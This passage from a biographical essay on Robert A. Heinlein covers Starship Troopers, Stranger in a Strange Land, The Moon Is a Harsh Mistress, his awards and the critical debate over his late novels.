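Heinlein kept writing for adults during these years. *Double Star* (1956), in which a failed actor has to impersonate a leading politician, won a Hugo. The Encyclopedia describes it as probably his best adult novel of the decade.

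### The thirteenth book

On 5 April 1958 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy placed a newspaper advertisement calling on the United States to stop testing nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Heinlein was furious. He and Virginia set up the Patrick Henry League, named after the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death, and paid for their own advertisement. Author Wars' *Who Are the Heirs of Patrick Henry?* gives the advertisement's full title as "Who Are the Heirs of Patrick Henry? Stand Up and Be Counted!" The advertisement won little support, and President Eisenhower suspended testing later that year.

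Eisenhower's decision to suspend nuclear tests provoked Heinlein to put aside the manuscript that became *Stranger in a Strange Land* and write *Starship Troopers* in a few weeks. Gifford (1996), in *The Nature of "Federal Service" in Robert A. Heinlein's Starship Troopers*, writes that the Soviet Union had by then broken its promise and resumed testing with some of its largest weapons, but those tests began in 1961, two years after the novel came out.

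Heinlein wrote *Starship Troopers* as his next juvenile. He told Blassingame that he was "omitting all cleavage and bed games" so that Dalgliesh could publish it alongside the others, though he expected her to dislike parts of it. After twelve profitable books, Scribner's rejected it with what Heinlein called a "brisk little note", as cold and uninformative as a printed rejection slip. He blamed Charles Scribner as well as Dalgliesh, and never offered the firm another book.

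The Encyclopedia says that Scribner's objected to the violence, while other critics suspect that the politics were the problem. If the note was as uninformative as Heinlein said, it can't show which explanation is right. Both are plausible reasons to keep the novel off a children's list, since it includes floggings, a hanging and long speeches in favour of corporal punishment.

Peter Israel, an editor at G. P. Putnam's Sons, bought the manuscript of *Starship Troopers* and approved changes to make it more suitable for adults. When someone at a sales conference asked whether it was for adults or children, he suggested letting the readers decide. *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* serialised it as "Starship Soldier" in October and November 1959, and Putnam published the book on 5 November. It won the Hugo the following year.

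### Who gets to vote?

Juan Rico, the narrator, begins as another Heinlein teenager who knows little about his own society. He comes from a rich family and enlists after high school, partly to impress a girl. He wants to be a pilot but fails all the relevant aptitude tests and is assigned to the Mobile Infantry, whose soldiers fight in powered armour. Of the 2,009 recruits who start training with him, 187 finish. By then humanity is at war with the Arachnids, or Bugs, an alien species organised like ants. Rico fights in a disastrous attack on their home planet and works his way up to officer.

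Much of *Starship Troopers* takes place in classrooms, where instructors explain how the Terran Federation works. Its central rule is that only people who have completed a term of Federal Service, normally two years, may vote or hold office. Anyone over eighteen can volunteer, and the doctors can't reject anyone who can understand the oath, but recruits have no say in where they go. They can't vote until they leave the service, so a career soldier may wait twenty years. People who don't serve still have freedom of speech and assembly, and most never bother to enlist. Rico's father is proud that his family has stayed out of politics for a century.

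The system began by accident. *A Heinlein Concordance* (Cowan, 2004) traces it to Aberdeen, Scotland, where war veterans formed a militia to control crime after governments collapsed. They let only other veterans join, and after a generation or so this emergency measure became law.

At officer school, Major Reid asks the cadets why the rule works. One suggests that veterans are cleverer, which Reid calls preposterous. Another says they are more disciplined, but Reid replies that they don't necessarily stay disciplined after leaving the service. He argues that every voter has shown, through difficult voluntary service, that he puts the group's welfare ahead of his own advantage. In Reid's view, people who want to control the state must first be willing to risk their lives for it.

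Reid's argument has an obvious gap, because two years of service at eighteen don't show how someone will vote at fifty. A selfish person could also serve a term to gain political power. Reid's main defence is that the system has worked well, but Heinlein decided how well it worked because he wrote the novel.

### Is it militarist?

The book soon earned Heinlein a reputation as a militarist, and some critics called him a fascist. H. Bruce Franklin wrote that "militarism animates every page". Wood, in *The Utopian Dimension of Starship Troopers*, largely agrees but thinks the label leaves out other things in the novel, especially its interest in education. He also notes that its society has no racial prejudice. Heinlein reveals late in the novel that Rico is Filipino and treats this as unremarkable. The state must find a place for every volunteer, and badly disabled veterans teach at the officer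 school.

Wood's most interesting criticism is that the system needs wars. In peacetime, Rico's father can call Federal Service "parasitism, pure and simple", and nobody in his world can easily prove him wrong. Heinlein then wins the argument for the soldiers by giving them an enemy. The Bugs destroy Buenos Aires and kill Rico's mother, and his father enlists too.

EBSCO's *Starship Troopers by Robert A. Heinlein* defends the novel by arguing that its society has no conscription, which Heinlein also opposed in real life, and that its government is not military because serving soldiers can't vote. The voting ban rules out government by serving generals, but if Federal Service is military, the whole electorate consists of former soldiers.

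Heinlein replied to his critics in *Expanded Universe*, a 1980 collection of his shorter work with new commentary. He cheerfully admitted that *Starship Troopers* glorifies the military, and the infantry above all, but denied that it gives the vote only to ex-soldiers. He argued that a veteran need not have served in the military, giving the example of a veteran fireman. He said the novel states "flatly and more than once" that only one veteran in twenty has served in the armed forces. The other 95% of voters, he said, were what his readers would call former civil servants.

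If Heinlein was right, the vote is a reward for public service in general, and much of the case against the book falls apart. Gifford, a great admirer of his, went through the novel and collected every passage that bears on the question. He found no such statement anywhere, and plenty of evidence against it:

- The recruiting sergeant tells Rico that a term is either real military service or "a most unreasonable facsimile thereof".
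- Rico asks the doctor who examines him whether he is serving a term. The doctor is shocked, and says he is a civilian employee.
- Civilian clerks work in the office at Rico's training camp. Later, Rico says that civilians fill all the soft, safe jobs.
- Merchant sailors have tried repeatedly to have their work count as Federal Service, and failed.
- A recruit of thirty-five whose health breaks down in training refuses a discharge and becomes a cook on a troop ship. An office job would have suited him better if the service had any to offer.

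Some passages do support Heinlein, because they suggest that many voters have never fought. The sergeant complains that the services don't need so many soldiers and have had to invent dirty, dangerous jobs for the rest. Reid says that in peacetime most veterans come from "non-combatant auxiliary services". But he describes even these people as "harried, overworked and endangered", and the jobs that the characters mention, in labour battalions, logistics and military research, don't sound like the civil service.

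Gifford offers two explanations for how Heinlein could have got his own book wrong. He suspects that the commentary in *Expanded Universe* began as telephone interviews, because it contains apparent mishearings, such as "Gondor" for "Gondour" in the title of a Mark Twain story. A mishearing might explain a misspelling, but hardly a claim as specific as one in twenty. Gifford also suggests that Heinlein always meant most of the service to be civilian and left this out in his hurry to finish. This is more plausible, but it would mean that Heinlein's critics had read the published novel correctly.

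## How did the 1960s novels and the awards make him the dean of the field?

### A Martian named Smith

Heinlein now returned to the manuscript he had put aside to write *Starship Troopers*. The idea dated from an evening in 1948, when he and Virginia were trying to think of stories and she suggested a new *Jungle Book* in which Martians, instead of wolves, bring up a human child. He worked on the story off and on through the 1950s, under titles such as *The Heretic* and *A Martian Named Smith*. He later said he had been in no hurry, because he couldn't sell such a story until public attitudes changed.

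Putnam wanted *Stranger in a Strange Land* shortened, so Heinlein cut about 60,000 words from a manuscript of roughly 220,000. The novel came out on 1 June 1961. At 408 pages, it was still his longest book so far, according to EBSCO's *Heinlein Publishes Stranger in a Strange Land*. Virginia arranged for Putnam to publish the uncut text in 1991. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the longer version smoother, but Heinlein had preferred the shorter one. In a 1972 letter, he denied that anyone had censored him and said he had only trimmed padding. He explained that he had learned to write for the pulps, which paid "by the yard rather than by the package". He also added some passages while cutting, so neither edition contains everything.

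The hero, Valentine Michael Smith, is born on the first crewed expedition to Mars and is its only survivor. Martians raise him, and a second expedition brings him to Earth as a young man. He has a vast fortune and, by one reading of human law, owns Mars, so the government confines him to a hospital. A nurse, Gillian Boardman, smuggles him to the home of Jubal Harshaw, an elderly popular writer who is also a doctor and a lawyer. Harshaw negotiates his freedom and answers his questions about Earth. Smith then studies its religions, works as a carnival magician and founds a church. In the end he lets a mob kill him.

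Like Thorby in *Citizen of the Galaxy*, Smith is an outsider who needs everything explained, but the society he is learning about is close to the readers' own. When Smith can't see the point of monogamy, money or the fear of death, readers have to work out whether they can defend them.

Heinlein is hardest on organised religion. The Fosterites, a hugely popular church, let members drink, gamble and have sex with the church's sponsorship, but treat the same acts as sins anywhere else. Smith borrows some of their methods for his Church of All Worlds. His followers learn Martian, become "water brothers" by sharing a glass of water, and live and sleep together without jealousy. They tell one another "Thou art God", which means roughly that everyone is responsible for the world and can't leave it to a higher power.

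The commune works because learning Martian gives its members extraordinary control over their minds and bodies, so its success is weak evidence that free love would work for people without those powers. Smith also makes people he judges unworthy vanish for good, and he feels no guilt about killing them because the afterlife is real in the novel. The Encyclopedia describes the book as a fantasy for this reason, and perhaps not a very adult one. Heinlein said in his defence that he had been asking questions, not offering answers, and he called the novel "an invitation to think – not to believe".

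Smith's word "grok" literally means "to drink" in Martian, an important act on a planet with hardly any water. To grok something is to understand it so completely that you merge with it, as water becomes part of the person who drinks it. Science fiction fans took up the word in the 1960s, followed by hippies and computer programmers, and it is now in the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

### The student bestseller

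Orville Prescott of The New York Times called *Stranger* a "disastrous mishmash", and the reviewer for the magazine Galaxy thought Heinlein had attempted too much. Science fiction fans liked it more, and *1962 Hugo Awards* lists it as the winner for best novel, ahead of books by Harry Harrison and Clifford Simak.

*Stranger* found its largest audience later in the decade, when students made it a cult book. The Encyclopedia attributes this to the book's irreverence and its apparent support for free love and mysticism. Avon published a paperback in 1962, although EBSCO dates the paperback to 1968. The 1968 edition was Berkley's, and it arrived in time for the student craze. The novel became the first science fiction novel on The New York Times Book Review's bestseller list. By 1997 it had sold over 100,000 hardbacks and nearly five million paperbacks.

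Some readers treated *Stranger in a Strange Land* as a manual. In 1968 Tim Zell founded a real Church of All Worlds, which practiced water-sharing as in the novel. Heinlein exchanged letters with him but never joined. In *The Stars Our Destination*, a Wall Street Journal review of Patterson's second volume, Sandlin (2014) writes that the hippies both amused and appalled Heinlein. Heinlein sent Jefferson Airplane a whimsical fan letter giving the band permission to quote his novels in their lyrics.

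Sandlin also calls *Stranger* the bible of Charles Manson's murderous cult. The Encyclopedia mentions the connection only with the caveat that it depends on Manson's claims being true. A more ordinary complaint is that the women in Smith's commune are less free than they seem. The journalist Annalee Newitz summed it up as "We're all liberated, but the women still get the coffee."

### Revolt on the Moon

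Heinlein's next three novels, *Podkayne of Mars*, *Glory Road* and *Farnham's Freehold*, have few defenders. He returned to form with *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, which the magazine *If* serialised from December 1965 to April 1966 and Putnam published that June.

In 2075 the Moon is a penal colony of three million people, who live in underground cities. Most have served their sentences or were born there. After a few months in low gravity their bodies can no longer cope with Earth, so they cannot leave. The Lunar Authority, which governs them on Earth's behalf, mainly wants wheat. The colonists grow it with water from lunar ice, and an electromagnetic catapult throws it to Earth. None of that water comes back. If the shipments continue, the colony will have food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine.

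Because of this forecast, three people plan a revolution that initially has a one-in-seven chance of success. They are Mannie O'Kelly-Davis, a computer technician who narrates the novel in Moon slang; Wyoming Knott, a political agitator; and Bernardo de la Paz, an elderly professor with long experience of subversion.

The forecast comes from Mike, the Authority's master computer, which grew so large that it became conscious, though only Mannie has noticed. Mike is curious, has a sense of humour and quickly becomes Mannie's friend. He controls the telephones, keeps the conspirators' records and plays their chairman, Adam Selene, whom nobody can arrest because he doesn't exist. The critic Algis Budrys thought Mike was perhaps the most fully realised individual in the book, and later argued that Mike was its true protagonist and had been manipulating the humans.

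The conspirators organise their followers in small secret cells, so that a captured member can betray only a few others. The revolt starts sooner than they planned. Earth sends convict troops to police the colony, and after six of the soldiers commit a rape and two murders, the colonists riot and seize power. They hide this from Earth for a while by sending messages in the Warden's name. De la Paz sets up a congress, largely to keep the colony's amateur political theorists busy.

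The Moon declares independence on 4 July 2076. Mannie and de la Paz travel to Earth to argue for recognition, though de la Paz doesn't expect to get it. His real aim is to divide opinion on Earth and unite it on the Moon. Both happen, partly because local bigots get Mannie arrested for polygamy. Earth then sends infantry, who have better weapons but no experience of fighting in low gravity. The colonists wipe them out but suffer three times as many casualties.

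The colonists then use the wheat catapult to throw rocks at Earth, each of which hits with the energy of an atomic bomb. They choose thinly populated targets and announce the times in advance, but sightseers come to watch and are killed, which turns the public against the colonists. Earth's ships destroy the catapult and cut Mike off. Mannie keeps firing from a second, hidden catapult, with the trajectories entered by hand, until governments on Earth begin to concede. De la Paz dies just after proclaiming victory, and Mike never speaks again.

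### Free lunches

Life in the colony depends on custom far more than on law. Men outnumber women two to one, so most marriages involve more than two people. Mannie belongs to a line marriage, which adds new husbands and wives over time and so never has to end. His has nine members when the story begins, and Wyoming joins them. The Encyclopedia describes this as Heinlein's best case for group marriage, an idea that goes back to *For Us, the Living*.

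The colonists' motto is TANSTAAFL, short for "there ain't no such thing as a free lunch". The phrase was decades old, but Heinlein made the acronym popular. De la Paz wants the motto and a brass cannon on the new country's flag. He tells Mannie about a man with a pointless political job polishing the cannon outside a courthouse. The man feels he isn't getting ahead, so he spends his savings on a cannon and goes into business for himself. Heinlein wanted to call the novel *The Brass Cannon*, and he owned a small brass cannon that he fired every Fourth of July.

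Libertarians adopted the book. Sandlin says the economist Milton Friedman endorsed it, and the Libertarian Futurist Society put it in its hall of fame in 1983. The Encyclopedia treats it as a clear guide to Heinlein's views. It concludes that he was a right-wing anarchist, or libertarian, influenced by Social Darwinism, and that those who called him a fascist were wrong.

The plot fits this reading less well than de la Paz's speeches do. A few conspirators deceive almost everybody, encourage the unrest that leads to the riots, and use Mike to help fix the election that puts them in office. Their new government turns out much like any other, and Mannie and Wyoming give up politics. The joke about the cannon also weakens this reading. Sandlin reports that Heinlein became evasive when asked whether he was recommending such a revolution. Seven years earlier he had made an equally persuasive case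 for the very different state in *Starship Troopers*, so he probably meant neither society as a blueprint.

### The awards

Heinlein won his first Hugo for *Double Star*. The Hugo Awards' *1956 Hugo Awards* shows that it beat Asimov's *The End of Eternity*. *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* was eligible twice because its serial ran across two calendar years. The Hugo Awards' *1966 Hugo Awards* records that it lost the first time, when Frank Herbert's *Dune* and a novel by Roger Zelazny tied for the award.

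In March 1967 *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* also lost the Nebula, which members of the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) vote on. SFWA's *1966 Nebula Awards* lists two winners, Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* and Samuel R. Delany's *Babel-17*. That September Heinlein's novel beat both for the Hugo, according to The Hugo Awards' *1967 Hugo Awards*. He never won a Nebula, so his individual novels did better with fans than with fellow writers.

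| Year awarded | Award | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Hugo, novel | *Double Star* |
| 1960 | Hugo, novel | *Starship Troopers* |
| 1962 | Hugo, novel | *Stranger in a Strange Land* |
| 1967 | Hugo, novel | *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* |
| 2001 | Retro Hugo for 1950, novel | *Farmer in the Sky* |
| 2001 | Retro Hugo for 1950, novella | "The Man Who Sold the Moon" |
| 2001 | Retro Hugo for 1950, dramatic presentation | *Destination Moon* |
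| 2016 | Retro Hugo for 1940, novella | "If This Goes On—" |
| 2016 | Retro Hugo for 1940, novelette | "The Roads Must Roll" |
| 2018 | Retro Hugo for 1942, novel | *Beyond This Horizon* |
| 2018 | Retro Hugo for 1942, novella | "Waldo" |

Retro Hugos are awards that Worldcon members vote on decades later, for years that had no Hugos. Each is named for the year after the work appeared, so The Hugo Awards' *1951 Retro-Hugo Awards* covers work from 1950. There, *Farmer in the Sky* beat C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. The electorates were small. The Hugo Awards' *1941 Retro Hugo Awards Announced* (2016) reports 869 valid ballots, and The Hugo Awards' *1943 Retro Hugo Awards Announced* (2018) reports 703.

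The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Retro Hugo* warns that hindsight distorts these votes. Ray Bradbury, for instance, won as best fan writer of 1938 and 1940 because of books he wrote much later. Heinlein's seven Retro Hugos are therefore better evidence of his fame in this century than of what readers thought in the 1940s. Astounding's monthly polls are a more reliable guide to readers' opinions at the time. The 2025 Worldcon ratified a proposal to abolish the Retro Hugos.

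SFWA made Heinlein its first Grand Master in 1975. Some sources give 1974 because the honour is given with the Nebulas, which SFWA labels by the year of the work and presents the following spring, as it did with the 1966 awards in March 1967. SFWA's president chooses the Grand Master without a vote of the members and could originally name only six in a decade.

Heinlein was also guest of honour at Worldcon three times, in 1941, 1961 and 1976. The last was in Kansas City, where he had grown up. He held a blood drive there because he had needed several transfusions of a rare blood type during an illness in 1970. At conventions he asked fans who wanted his autograph to sign a pledge to donate blood.

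"Dean" was an informal nickname, with no clear origin, that described Heinlein's standing in the field. Readers of the trade magazine Locus voted him the best author of all time in 1973 and again in 1977. The word usually means the longest-serving member of a group, but Jack Williamson, the second Grand Master, had been publishing science fiction longer than Heinlein, since 1928. Admirers had also called Murray Leinster the dean, and they passed the name on to Williamson after Heinlein died.

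### After Apollo

In July 1969, nineteen years after *Destination Moon*, Heinlein joined Arthur C. Clarke and the newsreader Walter Cronkite on CBS to discuss the Apollo 11 Moon landing. According to Patterson, when Heinlein visited NASA in 1975, scientists and engineers crowded round to tell him that they had joined the space programme because of his books.

His own work was faltering. *I Will Fear No Evil* (1970) is about a rich, dying old man whose surgeons move his brain into the body of his young secretary. Sandlin recalls that a fan group gave it a plastic lemon nailed to a piece of plywood as a mock prize for the year's worst novel. Heinlein nearly died of peritonitis in 1970 and took more than two years to recover.

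*Time Enough for Love* (1973) brings back Lazarus Long, a nearly immortal man from the Future History, and eventually sends him to the Kansas City of Heinlein's childhood. Heinlein published no new novel for seven years, as his health failed again. Surgeons bypassed a blocked artery in his neck in 1978. The following year he told a congressional hearing that inventions from the space programme were helping old and disabled people.

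He returned with *The Number of the Beast* (1980), whose characters travel between universes, including the land of Oz. He received a $500,000 advance for it, about 7,000 times what Campbell had paid for "Life-Line", without adjusting for inflation. *Friday* (1982), about a secret agent who is an artificial person, and *Job* (1984), a satire on religion, pleased more of his old readers. *The Cat Who Walks Through Walls* (1985) and *To Sail Beyond the Sunset* (1987) returned to Lazarus Long and his relatives. Heinlein died on 8 May 1988, aged eighty.

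### Did he get worse?

Alexei Panshin argued that Heinlein had once dealt in facts but came to deal in "opinions-as-facts". In "The Roads Must Roll", Heinlein had worked his explanations into the plot. In the late novels, a wise old character often explains what Heinlein thinks about sex or government, and no other character can prove him wrong. The Encyclopedia agrees with Panshin and adds that the characters have become too much alike. Most are either disposable or members of one enormous family whose head speaks for Heinlein, which leaves little conflict for a plot to resolve if they all agree.

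Sandlin similarly complains that nothing is at stake in these books, and suspects that the Manson murders of August 1969 frightened Heinlein out of writing persuasively. The dates make this doubtful, since *Galaxy* was already serialising *I Will Fear No Evil* in July 1970. Gifford blames that novel's faults on Heinlein's peritonitis, which is a simpler explanation but can't account for the books Heinlein wrote after he recovered.

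Farah Mendlesohn, a historian and critic, is more sympathetic in *The Pleasant Profession of Robert A. Heinlein* (2019), though still critical. Mendlesohn reads the late novels as a continuation of Heinlein's lifelong interest in how people should treat one another, and takes their ideas about gender and family seriously. On this view, *I Will Fear No Evil* is worth reading as an attempt to imagine living as the other sex, even where it goes wrong. Hugo voters still shortlisted *Time Enough for Love*, *Friday* and *Job*, though none of them won.

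The two sides are partly judging different things. Mendlesohn is interested in what Heinlein was trying to think through, while Panshin and the Encyclopedia object to how he turned it into fiction. Panshin and the Encyclopedia have the better case about the fiction, but "decline" may be the wrong word. Free love, unusual families and long lectures were already in *For Us, the Living*, which no publisher would take. For the next twenty years he wrote for Campbell, the Post and Dalgliesh, who could all turn him down, so he had to fit his opinions into stories they would buy. By 1980 he no longer had to, because his name alone could sell a book.
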